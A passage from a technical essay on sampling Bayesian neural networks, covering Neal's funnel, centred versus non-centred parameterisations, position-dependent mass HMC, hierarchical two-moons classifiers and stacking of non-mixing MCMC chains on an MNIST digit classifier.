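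Gibbs draws take almost no computation, so one remedy is to make them more often. Neal proposes replacing each long HMC trajectory with many short ones that keep most of their momentum, so that the weights still travel in a consistent direction and the scales are updated after each short trajectory. But to remain correct, the sampler must reverse the momentum after each rejection, which sends the chain back the way it came. Keeping rejections rare takes a smaller step size and hence more gradients. Neal has also worked on a way of clustering the rejections together, which eases the problem. Even with more frequent Gibbs draws, though, the scale can move only as fast as the weights' sum of squares does.

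### Sampling weights and scales together

The alternative is to include log σ in HMC along with the weights, so that both move in the same trajectory. Software such as Stan does this by default, using NUTS. The GitHub user mjbajwa set up a comparison, *BNNs*, to test whether HMC can sample the scales of a hierarchical network without a separate method for each group of parameters. The repository has versions of the model in Stan (centred and non-centred), PyMC3, TensorFlow Probability and Pyro/NumPyro, with FBM as the benchmark. Its sample results are plots for a one-dimensional problem, and it has no table of errors, effective sample sizes or running times.

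Users of Stan's forum compared the two programs more informally in the thread *Bayesian Neural Networks using R. Neal's code*. One user had used FBM in nuclear physics and wanted to move to Stan. Another fitted a classification network in Stan without learned scales and found that it predicted well and ran much faster than FBM. But individual weights jumped between modes (separate peaks of the posterior) within a single chain, while in FBM they stayed in one. Adding learned scales to the Stan model nearly doubled its running time. The jumping began to disappear, but several modes remained, and switching to the non-centred form made no difference to them. The two programs' predictions looked similar throughout, but their posteriors for individual weights differed.

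One reply in the thread suggested that FBM may stay in a single mode because its HMC doesn't mix well enough to move between modes that Stan does reach. This can't be resolved by looking at either program's weights, since a jump may only reorder the hidden units, which is harmless. The comparison was also far from controlled, because FBM uses gamma hyperpriors, a fixed number of leapfrog steps and a step size that the user must tune, while Stan runs NUTS. On a realistic problem with 13 inputs and two hidden layers of 10 units, separate Stan chains usually ended up in different modes.

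The public evidence indicates that joint sampling can match the predictions of Neal's method on small problems, but it is unclear which method explores the scales better. The thread has no effective sample sizes for σ, the quantity that alternation should sample worst. In 2022, Neal listed as future work finding out whether to update the scales separately or within HMC and, if within HMC, how best to do it.

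## Neal's funnel: why scales and weights are hard to sample together

Moving log σ and the weights in one HMC trajectory does away with Neal's alternation, but it exposes HMC to an awkward density. Neal (2003), in *Slice Sampling*, wrote that density down in its simplest form. One variable $v$ sets the variance of $n$ others:

$$v \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 3^2), \qquad w_i \mid v \sim \mathcal{N}(0, e^{v}), \quad i = 1, \dots, n$$

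His version has nine $w_i$, so ten dimensions in all. A page of his software documentation, *Sampling from a Funnel Distribution in Ten Dimensions*, presents the distribution as simple, but notes that simple plots may not show the dangers of sampling from it.

With $v = \log \sigma^2$, the funnel is the prior of one layer with a learned scale. The hyperprior on σ is log-normal with a median of 1, and σ lies between 0.05 (at $v = -6$) and 20 (at $v = 6$) with about 95% probability. If one weight is plotted horizontally and $v$ vertically, the density is 400 times narrower at $v = -6$ than at $v = 6$, which gives it the shape of a funnel. A network's posterior keeps this shape for any layer whose weights the data barely constrain, because the prior then determines where those weights can be.

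### One step size for two widths

The curvature of the potential energy in the direction of a weight is $1/\sigma^2 = e^{-v}$. Betancourt and Girolami (2013), in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Hierarchical Models*, give the condition for a stable leapfrog simulation as $\varepsilon\sqrt{\lambda} < 2$ for every eigenvalue λ of the curvature matrix. For the weights this means $\varepsilon < 2\sigma$, which is 0.1 in the neck and 40 in the mouth. (The curvature along $v$ itself, about $n/2$, sets a lower limit in the mouth, but giving $v$ a larger mass in the simulation raises it.)

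Chok (2026) shows in *From Continuous Dynamics to Practical Gradient-Based Samplers* that exact Hamiltonian motion on a standard Gaussian for a time of π/2 ends at a point independent of the start. For weights of spread σ, the time is πσ/2. With a step size ε of 0.05, which is safe in the neck, this takes two steps in the neck and about 630 in the mouth, and each step requires a gradient over the whole data set.

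With a larger step of ε = 0.5, the simulation is unstable wherever σ is below 0.25, a region that holds 18% of the probability. A trajectory that enters this region gains energy without limit, and the acceptance test rejects it. Software reports this as a divergent transition. The chain therefore seldom enters the neck, and its averages are biased towards large scales. *Delayed rejection Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for sampling multiscale distributions* (2021) points out that the estimated effective sample size can be too high for such a chain.

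Automatic tuning can make the problem worse, because warm-up chooses a step size that suits the regions the chain has already visited. In a funnel with 50 weights, Betancourt and Girolami found that the simulation began to diverge at an acceptance rate of 0.651, the theoretical optimum for HMC. They advise raising the target rate, which shrinks the step, until the estimates of $v$ stop changing and divergences become rare.

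### Why smaller steps are not enough

Even a perfect simulation would cross the funnel slowly, because of its energy. Up to a constant, the potential energy is

$$U(v, w) = \frac{1}{2} e^{-v} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i^2 + \frac{n}{2} v + \frac{v^2}{18}.$$

At any given $v$ the first term averages $n/2$, because the spread of the weights is proportional to σ. This leaves the tilt $\frac{n}{2}v$, which raises the potential energy by $6n$ between $v = -6$ and $v = 6$, or by 1,320 for the 220 first-layer weights of the small network.

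The energy for the climb comes from the momentum. With $n + 1$ unknowns, a fresh momentum draw has an average kinetic energy of $(n+1)/2$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(n+1)/2}$. For 220 weights, the average is about 110 and the standard deviation about 10.5. Betancourt and Girolami estimate that potential energy changes within one trajectory by about half the number of dimensions, which would be the whole 110. *Adaptive Riemannian Manifold Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with Hierarchical Metric* (Kailas, Vihola and Wallin, 2026) uses the standard deviation instead. The standard deviation is the better guide to a typical move, because a trajectory normally ends with about as much kinetic energy as it started with, so only the fluctuation around the average is available for climbing. The descent is no easier, because a chain at equilibrium makes each move as often as its reverse.

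If a trajectory can change the energy by $\sqrt{n/2}$ and the slope in $v$ is $n/2$, it moves $v$ by $\sqrt{2/n}$ and log σ by half that, $1/\sqrt{2n}$. For 100 weights this is 7%, the same as the chance deviation that drove the random walk in Neal's alternating sampler. Doubling σ in random steps of that size takes about 100 trajectories. So when the data say little about a layer, sampling its scale and weights together with HMC gains rather little over alternating between them.

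Betancourt and Girolami saw this in a funnel with 100 weights, where neither random-walk Metropolis nor a Gibbs sampler had covered the range of $v$ after 2,500 iterations. HMC explored more efficiently but still drifted up and down in a random walk, which they judged too slow to make such models practical.

Samplers that adapt their step size to the local curvature fix the instability but are still subject to the energy limit. Chok describes one that draws each step size at random, with a typical value that falls as the gradient grows. In delayed rejection, a related idea, the sampler tries again with a smaller step after a rejection.

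### Why maximising over both fails

The tilt also explains why one cannot simply train the scales together with the weights. If all $n$ weights in a layer are zero, the joint density contains a factor $\sigma^{-n}$ from their prior, and this factor grows without bound as σ goes to 0. A hyperprior with positive density at σ = 0, such as a half-normal, does not prevent this, and the likelihood stays fixed at the positive value it has when those weights are zero. The joint density therefore has no maximum, and it grows without bound toward a network that ignores its inputs.

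The same thing shows up in the training loss. Substituting the best $\sigma^2$ for given weights, their mean square, leaves a penalty of

$$\frac{n}{2} \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j^2\Big)$$

in place of weight decay. Making 220 weights ten times smaller lowers this penalty by 220 × ln 10, about 507, and the next factor of ten lowers it by 507 again. The damage to the fit levels off once the network's output is constant. An optimiser may still stop at a local minimum with sensible weights, but nothing makes that minimum the best one.

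A hyperprior that vanishes fast enough at zero keeps the density bounded, but the density's peak still isn't useful. Neal's log-normal hyperprior puts the peak at $w = 0$ and $v = -4.5n$. For nine weights that is $v = -40.5$, which is more than 13 standard deviations below the hyperprior's mean and makes σ around $10^{-9}$.

Sampling avoids this problem because probability is density times volume. The region where $n$ weights all lie within about σ of zero has a volume proportional to $\sigma^n$, which cancels the $\sigma^{-n}$ in the density. The neck is much denser than the mouth but has much less volume, so the two hold comparable amounts of probability. Methods that fit σ by optimisation also have to account for volume, by averaging over the weights before maximising.

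### Sampling standardised weights

The usual remedy is a change of variables. Instead of $w$, the sampler works with standardised weights $z$, and the program computes $w = \sigma z$ before running the network:

$$z_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1), \qquad w_i = \sigma z_i$$

The model is the same, since $\sigma z_i$ has the distribution $\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$. What changes is the density that HMC sees. Changing variables from $w$ to $z$ multiplies the density by $\sigma^n$, which cancels the factor $\sigma^{-n}$ from the prior. In terms of energy, it removes the tilt $\frac{n}{2}v$. For the prior alone,

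$$U(v, z) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i^2 + \frac{v^2}{18}.$$

This is the energy of independent Gaussians, with a standard deviation of 1 for each $z_i$ and 3 for $v$. One step size works everywhere, and $v$ can cross its whole range without changing the typical energy of the weights. Statisticians call this the non-centred form. In the original version, called the centred form, the sampler moves $w$ itself.

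For a network the log posterior becomes

$$\log p(z, \log\sigma \mid D) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \sigma z) - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j^2 + \log p(\log \sigma) + \text{const}.$$

The penalty on $z$ has a fixed coefficient, and σ now enters through the likelihood. The extra computation is negligible because backpropagation already supplies the likelihood's gradient for each weight $w_j$. Multiplying that gradient by σ gives the gradient for $z_j$, and summing each weight times its gradient gives the gradient for log σ.

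### Informative data bring the funnel back

Non-centring removes the dependence between weights and scale in the prior. The likelihood can put it back. Take a single weight and suppose the data amount to a measurement $y$ of it with error $s$. Given σ, the posterior standard deviations are

$$\mathrm{sd}(w) = \frac{\sigma s}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + s^2}}, \qquad \mathrm{sd}(z) = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + s^2}}.$$

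The table gives both at three scales, for weak data ($s = 10$) and strong data ($s = 0.1$).

| Data | Sampled variable | σ = 0.05 | σ = 1 | σ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | $w$ (centred) | 0.05 | 0.995 | 8.9 |
| Weak | $z$ (non-centred) | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.45 |
| Strong | $w$ (centred) | 0.045 | 0.0995 | 0.10 |
| Strong | $z$ (non-centred) | 0.89 | 0.0995 | 0.005 |

With weak data, the width of the centred variable changes by a factor of 179 and that of the non-centred variable by 2.2. With strong data, the two factors swap. If the data fix $w$ near 2, then $z = w/\sigma$ has to stay near $2/\sigma$ as $\sigma$ changes. The range allowed for $z$ narrows as $\sigma$ grows, so the non-centred funnel has its neck at large scales.

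In a test with a ten-dimensional hierarchical model, Betancourt and Girolami found the non-centred form more efficient when the measurements were noisy, by a margin that grew with the model's dimension. They add that when the centred form is more efficient, there is often so much data that a learned scale is hardly needed. Chok similarly notes that with enough data the posterior becomes roughly Gaussian, and the centred form can then be harmless.

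The data usually determine some of a network's weights better than others. They may determine a few weights in a layer and barely constrain hundreds more, yet all of them share one σ. Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida conclude that neither the centred nor the non-centred form is better in all cases. Neither form helps with multiple modes, which may be why the separate peaks remained after the Stan forum user switched to the non-centred form.

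### The two forms measured

Yallup (2026), in *Nested Sampling with Slice-within-Gibbs*, ran NUTS in both forms on a funnel with 10 weights and on models of real data. One of these describes radon levels in 85 Minnesota counties. The other, a stochastic volatility model, infers a hidden volatility for every observation in a series of S&P 500 returns, first for 100 observations and then for all 2,516. The table compares the cost of one effective draw:

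| Model | Unknowns | Gradients per effective draw, centred | Gradients per effective draw, non-centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funnel | 11 | about 7,000 | 6 |
| Radon levels | 91 | 400 | 110 |
| Volatility, 100 observations | 103 | 970 | 2,200 |
| Volatility, 2,516 observations | 2,519 | 17,500 | 280 |

On the funnel, the centred chains had many divergent transitions and an effective sample size of 40, which is probably an overestimate because they never explored the whole funnel. The non-centred chains had an effective sample size of 9,577. This is more than the 6,000 draws Yallup kept, which can happen when successive draws are negatively correlated.

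The shorter volatility series is the exception, where the non-centred form often diverged and the centred form did not. On the full series neither diverged, and the non-centred form needed about 60 times less computation. The better form can evidently change with the amount of data, even within one model. Trying both on a short run is sensible, since switching takes a line or two of code.

The funnel also makes estimates of the marginal likelihood unreliable. NUTS doesn't produce such an estimate, so Yallup tested sequential Monte Carlo, which carries a population of points from the prior to the posterior in stages, here moving them with HMC. The true log marginal likelihood of the funnel was −52.98. The centred form gave −56.70 on average, which understates the marginal likelihood about 40-fold. The non-centred form gave −53.99, with a spread of 1.75 between runs. The method's own error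 estimates, 0.04 for the centred form and 0.06 for the non-centred form, were both far too small.

Yallup's own method gave −53.03 in the centred form. It updates the shared scale and each group's parameters in turn, and it is fast because changing one group's parameters affects only that group's data. This shortcut doesn't work in an ordinary neural network, because almost every weight affects the prediction for every example.

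### Letting the mass depend on position

A different approach keeps the weights as they are and changes the physics. In ordinary HMC each unknown has a constant mass. Riemannian HMC lets the mass matrix $M$ vary with position, so the momentum is a draw from $\mathcal{N}(0, M(q))$ and the total energy is

$$H(q, p) = U(q) + \frac{1}{2} p^\top M(q)^{-1} p + \frac{1}{2} \log |M(q)|.$$

For the funnel, the natural mass for each weight is the curvature of $U$ along it, $e^{-v}$. Weights are heavy in the neck and light in the mouth, and they move at a speed proportional to σ, so a single step size suits both. The last term of $H$ equals $-\frac{n}{2}v$, which cancels the tilt in $U$. The position-dependent mass therefore addresses both the energy limit and the instability.

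Non-centring is a special case of using a position-dependent mass matrix. Kailas and colleagues show that HMC on $z$ with unit masses is equivalent to HMC on $w$ with a particular matrix of this kind. That matrix also couples $v$ to the weights, so all the weights stretch or shrink together when $v$ moves.

The general form of Riemannian HMC takes much more computation per step. The force on each unknown depends on the momentum, so the leapfrog update becomes an equation that the program has to solve by iteration. An inaccurate solution breaks the reversibility that the acceptance rule relies on and biases the draws. Each step also needs the derivatives of $M$ and linear algebra on it. For a dense matrix over the 17,457 parameters of Neal's molecule network, one factorisation takes about 1.8 trillion operations, thousands of times as many as one gradient over his 3,000 molecules. Chok warns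 that an elaborate local metric can take more computation than it saves.

Kailas and colleagues avoid most of this with a restricted mass matrix. The scales have constant masses, and each weight has its own mass that depends only on the scales. Every update is then explicit, and each step needs one new gradient and a little extra arithmetic per weight. The sampler estimates the masses as it runs, using the size of the gradients at different scales.

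They tested this on a funnel with 20 weights, drawing 50,000 samples after 10,000 burn-in iterations. The new method needed about 350 gradient evaluations per effective draw of $v$, compared with about 33,000 for ordinary NUTS and about 100,000 for HMC with a fixed step of 0.01. Only the new method covered the full range of $v$, so the figures for the other two understate how many evaluations they need.

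A second test, which shows the effect of data, was a logistic regression with 100 observations and 20 coefficients, each with its own learned scale. Ordinary NUTS diverged in 8.9% of transitions. With a mass that followed only the prior's curvature, as in the pure funnel, 2.3% of transitions still diverged. Adding a constant to each coefficient's mass, to represent the likelihood's curvature, cut this to 0.01%. With the constant, the mass no longer becomes enormous when a scale is very small.

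On a pure funnel, non-centring still needs far fewer gradients: 6 per effective draw in Yallup's runs against 350 here, though Yallup's funnel had half as many weights and the software was different. Chok likewise advises reparameterising where possible and otherwise using a sampler that adapts to position. *Escaping Neal's Funnel* (2025) discusses another way to avoid the funnel, integrating the weights out of the model, but the integral has no closed form for most of a network's weights.

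### Eighteen small classifiers with a shared prior

The non-centred form suits a network for many small, related tasks. Wiecki (2018), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Neural Networks with Informative Priors*, built one for 18 versions of the two-moons problem, in which a classifier has to separate two interlocking crescents of points. Each version rotates the crescents by its own random angle. Each task has 50 test points and 50 training points, too few to learn the curved boundary reliably from scratch.

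Every task has its own network with two inputs, two hidden layers of five tanh units and one output, which makes 40 weights. Let $w_{ijc}$ be the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the network for task $c$. Wiecki's prior for each layer is

$$w_{ijc} = \mu_{ij} + \sigma z_{ijc}, \qquad z_{ijc} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1), \qquad \mu_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1), \qquad \sigma \sim \text{HalfNormal}(1).$$

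This model adds a prior mean $\mu_{ij}$ shared by all 18 networks. σ controls how much the tasks' weights vary around that mean, so a small σ makes the networks nearly identical. The posterior has 763 unknowns: 720 standardised weights, 40 means and 3 scales.

Sampling would be hard in the centred form. The middle layer has 450 weights under a single σ, so doubling or halving that σ would change the potential energy by about 312, while the kinetic energy of the 763 unknowns fluctuates by only about 20. Each task also has barely more training points than weights, so the data leave most individual weights loosely determined, which favours the non-centred form.

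Wiecki sampled the model with NUTS in the Python library PyMC3, using one chain, 5,000 tuning steps, a target acceptance rate of 0.9 and a starting point from variational inference. Aleyna Kara and Kevin Murphy later rewrote the example for another library, BlackJAX. Kara and Murphy, in *Hierarchical Bayesian Neural Networks*, used 1,000 warm-up steps and 500 draws, which took 74 seconds. Each version compares the hierarchical model with 18 separate Bayesian networks, whose weights all have a fixed $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ prior:

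| Version | Test accuracy, separate networks | Test accuracy, hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|
| Wiecki | 83.78% | 89.78% |
| Kara and Murphy | 82.56% | 87.44% |

The gains are 54 and 44 more correct answers out of 900 test points. They are unlikely to be luck, since two versions with different random data agree. Pooling all the data into one network did badly. Wiecki found that a single model with the task number as an extra input did no better than chance, and Kara and Murphy also call pooling poor, but neither gives a figure. The tasks' boundaries point in different directions, so a single boundary cannot match them all.

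The separate networks are reasonably accurate, but with 50 points each, averaging over the posterior gives a nearly straight boundary. The hierarchical networks recover the true Z-shaped boundary because all 900 training points help to determine the shared means.

These accuracies are good evidence for the shared prior but weaker evidence about the sampling, because neither version reports effective sample sizes, divergent transitions or a centred run for comparison. PyMC3 warned Wiecki that some convergence checks can't be run on a single chain.

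The same caution applies to Wiecki's interpretation of the learned scales. They were small in the first two layers and largest in the output layer, so the networks differed mostly there. He had expected the first layer to specialise, since it could simply undo the rotation. In Kara and Murphy's code, all 18 tasks share one output layer, so the specialisation has to happen in earlier layers. The hierarchical model still beats the separate networks by five points, so the networks can evidently absorb the rotation in more than one place.

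## A digit classifier with one learned scale per layer, sampled in Stan

Wiecki sampled his 18 small classifiers with one chain, so he could not check whether a second chain would give the same answer. Yao, Vehtari and Gelman (2020), in *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations*, ran 50 chains on a single network with a learned scale for each layer, and many of the chains disagreed. The network was one of their test problems for getting good predictions from chains that never agree.

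### The network and its scales

The task is to tell handwritten 1s from handwritten 2s. The 1,000 training images come from MNIST, a standard collection of scanned digits, and each has 784 pixels. The network has one hidden layer of 40 tanh units:

$$h_{ij} = \tanh\Big(\sum_{m=1}^{784} x_{im}\,\alpha_{mj}\Big), \qquad \Pr(y_i = k) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{40} h_{ij}\,\beta_{jk} + \phi_k\Big)$$

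Here $x_{im}$ is the brightness of pixel $m$ in image $i$, the α are input weights, the β are output weights and $\phi_k$ is an offset for class $k$. The priors are

$$\alpha_{mj} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_\alpha^2), \qquad \beta_{jk} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_\beta^2), \qquad \sigma_\alpha, \sigma_\beta \sim \text{HalfNormal}(3).$$

The input layer has 784 × 40 = 31,360 weights, about 31 per training image, and they all share $\sigma_\alpha$. The output layer has far fewer weights.

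A half-normal hyperprior with scale 3 has a median of 2 and puts 95% of its probability below 5.9. It is less vague than it looks, because each hidden unit sums over many pixels. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an image has 100 fully lit pixels. The input to a unit is then a sum of 100 independent weights, with standard deviation $10\sigma_\alpha$. At $\sigma_\alpha = 3$ that is 30, while tanh is within 1% of −1 or 1 once its input exceeds 2.65 in absolute value, so about 93% of the units would be saturated for any such image. Typical inputs near 1 would need a $\sigma_\alpha$ of about 0.1, and the hyperprior gives scales that small a probability under 3%. The prior therefore fairly strongly favors networks whose hidden units are mostly saturated. Dividing the hyperprior's width by √784 = 28 would avoid this, for the same reason that Neal divided output scales by √H.

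Saturation also shrinks the gradients that HMC uses. Each image's contribution to the likelihood gradient for a hidden unit's input weights is multiplied by the derivative of tanh, which is $1 - \tanh^2 u$ at input $u$. This is 0.07 at $u = 2$, 0.0002 at $u = 5$ and below $10^{-25}$ at $u = 30$. The likelihood is therefore almost flat in the input weights of a saturated unit, and changes only near weights where some image's input to the unit crosses zero.

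The images can't determine $\sigma_\alpha$ well in this regime either. The input weights are $\sigma_\alpha z$, with $z$ standardised, so if $z \cdot x$ is 10, the unit's output is practically 1 whether $\sigma_\alpha$ is 3 or 6. The images can rule out scales that are too small, but the upper end of the posterior depends mostly on the hyperprior.

### How well NUTS samples a layer's scale

Yao and colleagues report predictive scores for this network but no effective sample sizes for its scales. Because 31,360 weights share the scale $\sigma_\alpha$, the energy limit described under Neal's funnel would let it change by only about 0.4% per trajectory in the centred form, wherever the data barely constrain the weights.

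Lau (2018), in *Exploring Dynamic Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Neural Networks*, measured how well a learned scale mixes in a smaller digit classifier. Stan is not optimised for neural networks, so Lau rewrote much of its version of NUTS in PyTorch, a deep-learning library. Full-size MNIST images still needed too much memory and time, so the thesis uses 8 × 8 images of all ten digits, with 500 images for training. The network has 35 tanh units, and its 2,240 input weights share one learned scale with an inverse-gamma hyperprior on σ². Lau compared both forms of joint sampling with a Gibbs sampler like Neal's.

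| Sampler | Test error | ESS of σ² | Median ESS of all unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating (Gibbs) | 88.4% | 4 | 45 |
| Joint, centred | 25.8% | 5 | 1,037 |
| Joint, non-centred | 28.4% | 504 | 1,333 |

Lau kept a total of 4,000 draws from four chains, but an effective sample size of 5 means that each chain contributed roughly one independent value of the scale. This problem is not visible in the centred run's median ESS or test error.

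The Gibbs result is weak evidence against Neal's method. An error of 88.4% on ten classes is close to guessing, so the sampler had not found reasonable weights. It used a step size of 0.01 for every weight, whereas Neal's software derives the step sizes from the current scales. Lau tried other step sizes without success. The learned scale didn't improve prediction either, as a fixed standard normal prior gave an error of 23.4%.

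### An upper bound on the gradients

NUTS chooses its own trajectory length, but only up to a limit. Stan's *MCMC Sampling*, a chapter of its reference manual, gives the default limit as 10 doublings, or $2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$ leapfrog steps. If every iteration ran to the limit, the digit experiment would need

$$50 \text{ chains} \times 4{,}000 \text{ iterations} \times 1{,}023 \text{ gradients} \approx 205 \text{ million gradients},$$

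each over 1,000 images. This is an upper bound that follows from Stan's default, not a figure that Yao and colleagues report, and the true number could be much smaller. For a different model in the same paper they lowered the limit to 5 doublings, or 31 steps, which here would cut the bound to 6.2 million.

One chain computes at most 4.1 million gradients, less than half the 10 million in Neal's molecule run. If each gradient took 10 milliseconds, a chain that reached this limit would take about 11 hours, and 50 processors could run all the chains in that time.

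According to Stan's manual, very long trajectories usually mean that warm-up chose a small step size to suit regions of high curvature, so the sampler needs many steps to cross flat regions. A network of saturating units has both kinds of region. *It's all neural nets to me* (2025), a note on Gelman's blog site that includes Stan code for a network with two hidden layers, expresses doubt that Stan's algorithms could sample such a network when its layers are much wider than its input.

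### Differences between chains that don't matter

Chains can settle on very different weights that define the same function. Reordering the 40 hidden units, as before, does not change the output, which gives 40! ≈ 8 × 10⁴⁷ equivalent arrangements. Since tanh(−u) = −tanh(u), flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a tanh unit does not change the output either, and each unit can be flipped independently.

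Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry*, combine the two counts. A layer of $M$ tanh units has at least $M! \times 2^M$ equivalent versions, which is about $9 \times 10^{59}$ for 40 units and $1.31 \times 10^{254}$ for 128. The likelihood takes the same value at every version, as does the density of a Gaussian prior centred on zero with one scale per layer, so the posterior repeats each peak that many times.

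Yao and colleagues removed the reorderings by constraining the output weights to be in descending order, $\beta_1 \ge \beta_2 \ge \dots \ge \beta_{40}$, but this does not remove the sign flips. If a unit with output weight 1.5 flips, its output weight becomes −1.5, the units sort into a new order, and the network computes the same function. That leaves 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, copies of each network. Requiring the output weights to be positive as well would leave one.

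Rescaling between layers also adds variation. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying the unit's incoming weights by any positive $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ leaves the network's output unchanged. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) illustrates both kinds of symmetry with 10,000 sets of trained weights from networks with two hidden units. In a plot of the output weights, the main peak appears twice because the units can swap places, and rescaling appears to group other points around the peaks.

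Rescaling is only approximate for tanh units. When a unit's inputs are small, tanh(u) is close to u, so doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones has little effect on the network's output. When the unit is saturated, doubling the incoming weights has little effect even if the outgoing weights stay the same.

Several hidden units can also split the contribution of one. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) analyses this in ReLU networks with more hidden units than the target function needs. Because the split can be in any proportions, unlimited data removes the uncertainty about the function but not about the weights. Similarly, two tanh units with identical incoming weights can divide an output weight of 1.5 into 1.0 and 0.5, or into 0.75 and 0.75. Forty units are probably more than the digit classifier needs to tell a 1 from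 a 2, which leaves many ways to split weights like this.

Wiese and colleagues prove that the predictive distribution can be computed from one representative of each function, because every symmetric copy contributes the same amount to the average. A chain can therefore stay in one copy without affecting the predictions, provided it explores everything within that copy. By contrast, *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks* (2019) associates the extra modes created by symmetries with low acceptance rates, trapped chains and computing time wasted on equivalent solutions.

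### Modes that predict differently

Symmetric copies of a network assign the same probabilities to any given image, so symmetry can't be the reason some chains predict better than others. Chains with different scores are either sampling different functions or have not yet reached the posterior.

Chains that settle on different functions give different predictions. Suppose half the chains give a smudged image a 90% probability of being a 1 and the other half give it 30%, with little variation within each chain. The average is 60%, with large epistemic uncertainty. Anyone who ran a single chain would report either 90% or 30% with false confidence.

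Aki Vehtari, the second author of the stacking paper, had met this problem years earlier. In *Calculating layers in a Neural Net*, a thread on Stan's forum, he recalls working with models and samplers much like Neal's. They did well in simpler cases and scaled better with data than Gaussian processes. He knew that HMC was probably missing the narrow parts of the funnels, but he accepted this because repeated runs gave the same result and the omission acted as extra regularisation. He switched to Gaussian processes because of multimodality. Even long chains tended to end up in different modes, and in some applications the predictions differed too much between modes. He could not find a prior that would favour the kind of prediction he wanted.

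### Weighting chains by how well they predict

If chains disagree, the simplest remedy is to pool all their draws, which gives each chain equal weight. The result then depends on how many chains land in each mode, which depends on the starting points rather than the posterior.

Stacking chooses the weights by predictive performance instead. Let $p_k(y_i \mid y_{-i})$ be the probability that chain $k$ gives to the correct label of image $i$ when that image is left out of the training data. For weights $w_1, \dots, w_K$ that are non-negative and sum to 1, the mixture of all $K$ chains gives that label the probability

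$$q_i = w_1\, p_1(y_i \mid y_{-i}) + \dots + w_K\, p_K(y_i \mid y_{-i}).$$

Stacking picks the weights that make the total of $\log q_i$ over all the training images as large as possible.

Yao and colleagues add a very weak prior that pulls the weights slightly towards equality, which settles ties between chains that predict identically.

Stacking takes the logarithm of the weighted sum over chains, so it scores the mixture rather than each chain separately. Suppose chain A gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on half the images and 0.2 on the rest, and chain B does the reverse. Either chain alone has a mean log predictive density of −0.81, but an equal mixture gives every correct label a probability of 0.595 and scores −0.52. Adding eight bad chains that give every correct label a probability of 0.01, and weighting all ten equally, lowers the score to −2.06, worse than A or B alone.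 Stacking gives the bad chains essentially no weight and stays at −0.52.

Bayesian model averaging treats each chain's region as a separate model and weights it by its marginal likelihood. These weights would be right for the posterior if the regions didn't overlap and one could compute the marginal likelihoods. Pseudo-BMA, which takes less computation, weights each chain by the exponential of its total leave-one-out score. With 1,000 images, a chain that scores 0.01 better per image gets $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ times the weight of its rival, so in practice one chain gets nearly all the weight.

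### Scoring without refitting

Leaving out each image in turn would take 1,000 new runs for each of the 50 chains. It would also be ambiguous, since removing an image can move, merge or create modes, and a rerun from the same starting point might land somewhere else. Yao and colleagues instead reuse the existing draws. The posterior without image $i$ is proportional to the full posterior divided by $p(y_i \mid \theta)$, where θ stands for all the unknowns, so each draw $\theta_s$ gets the weight $1/p(y_i \mid \theta_s)$. With $S$ draws from a chain, the estimate is

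$$p_k(y_i \mid y_{-i}) \approx \frac{S}{\sum_{s=1}^{S} 1/p(y_i \mid \theta_s)}.$$

A single draw can dominate the estimate. Suppose 999 draws give an image's correct label a probability of 0.99 and one draw gives it 0.0001. The estimate is then 0.09, and that one draw carries 91% of the total weight. Without it, the estimate would be 0.99. Pareto-smoothed importance sampling (PSIS) reduces this problem by fitting a heavy-tailed distribution to the largest weights and replacing them with smoothed values. A large value of the fitted shape parameter, $\hat{k}$, means the tail is too heavy for a reliable estimate.

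On the digit classifier, the estimated $\hat{k}$ values were large enough to trigger the warning, and the leave-one-out scores did not match the scores on test images. With 31 weights per image, a single image can strongly influence the weights that fit it, and the draws then contain little information about the posterior without that image. Elsewhere in the paper, Yao and colleagues instead stack on a held-out validation set, which avoids the approximation but leaves fewer images for training.

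### What the 50 chains gave

Yao and colleagues scored everything on 2,167 test images and repeated the experiment with three ranges of random starting values. The ranges apply to the unconstrained parameters, so for a scale σ they apply to log σ. Read literally, a range of −50 to 50 would start some scales near $10^{-22}$ and others near $10^{21}$, and a range of −5 to 5 would start them between 0.007 and 148.

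Chains started from the widest range ended up far apart, and some scored so badly that they fell off the bottom of the plot. These chains lowered the performance of equal weighting, but even a large number of them did not affect stacking. Stacking beat the other weighting schemes even though its leave-one-out scores were unreliable. That is reassuring in practice, but the result comes from one data set, and the chains differed so much that rough scores were probably enough to tell good from bad.

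When the chains started in the narrowest range, −0.001 to 0.001, all 50 were essentially identical and reweighting did not improve the results. This was also the most efficient setting, but it may not have given the most accurate picture of the posterior. Comparing chains tests convergence only when they start from scattered points, and these all started in practically the same place, so they may have found the bulk of the posterior or only the same part of it.

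The intermediate range, −5 to 5, appears in the plots, but the discussion concentrates on the two extremes.

Stacking also allowed sampling to stop earlier. From the widest starting range, the stacked mixture after 1,500 iterations predicted better than the best single chain after 4,000. Model averaging and pseudo-BMA each effectively picked a single chain, and sometimes the wrong one. Equal weighting performed worst. Stacking adds little computation because it optimises only 50 numbers.

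### Whether the mixture is still the posterior

As Yao and colleagues note, a stacked mixture is generally not the posterior, even with unlimited data and draws. Stacking assigns each chain a weight based on how much it adds to the mixture's predictions, whereas the posterior weights each region by its probability.

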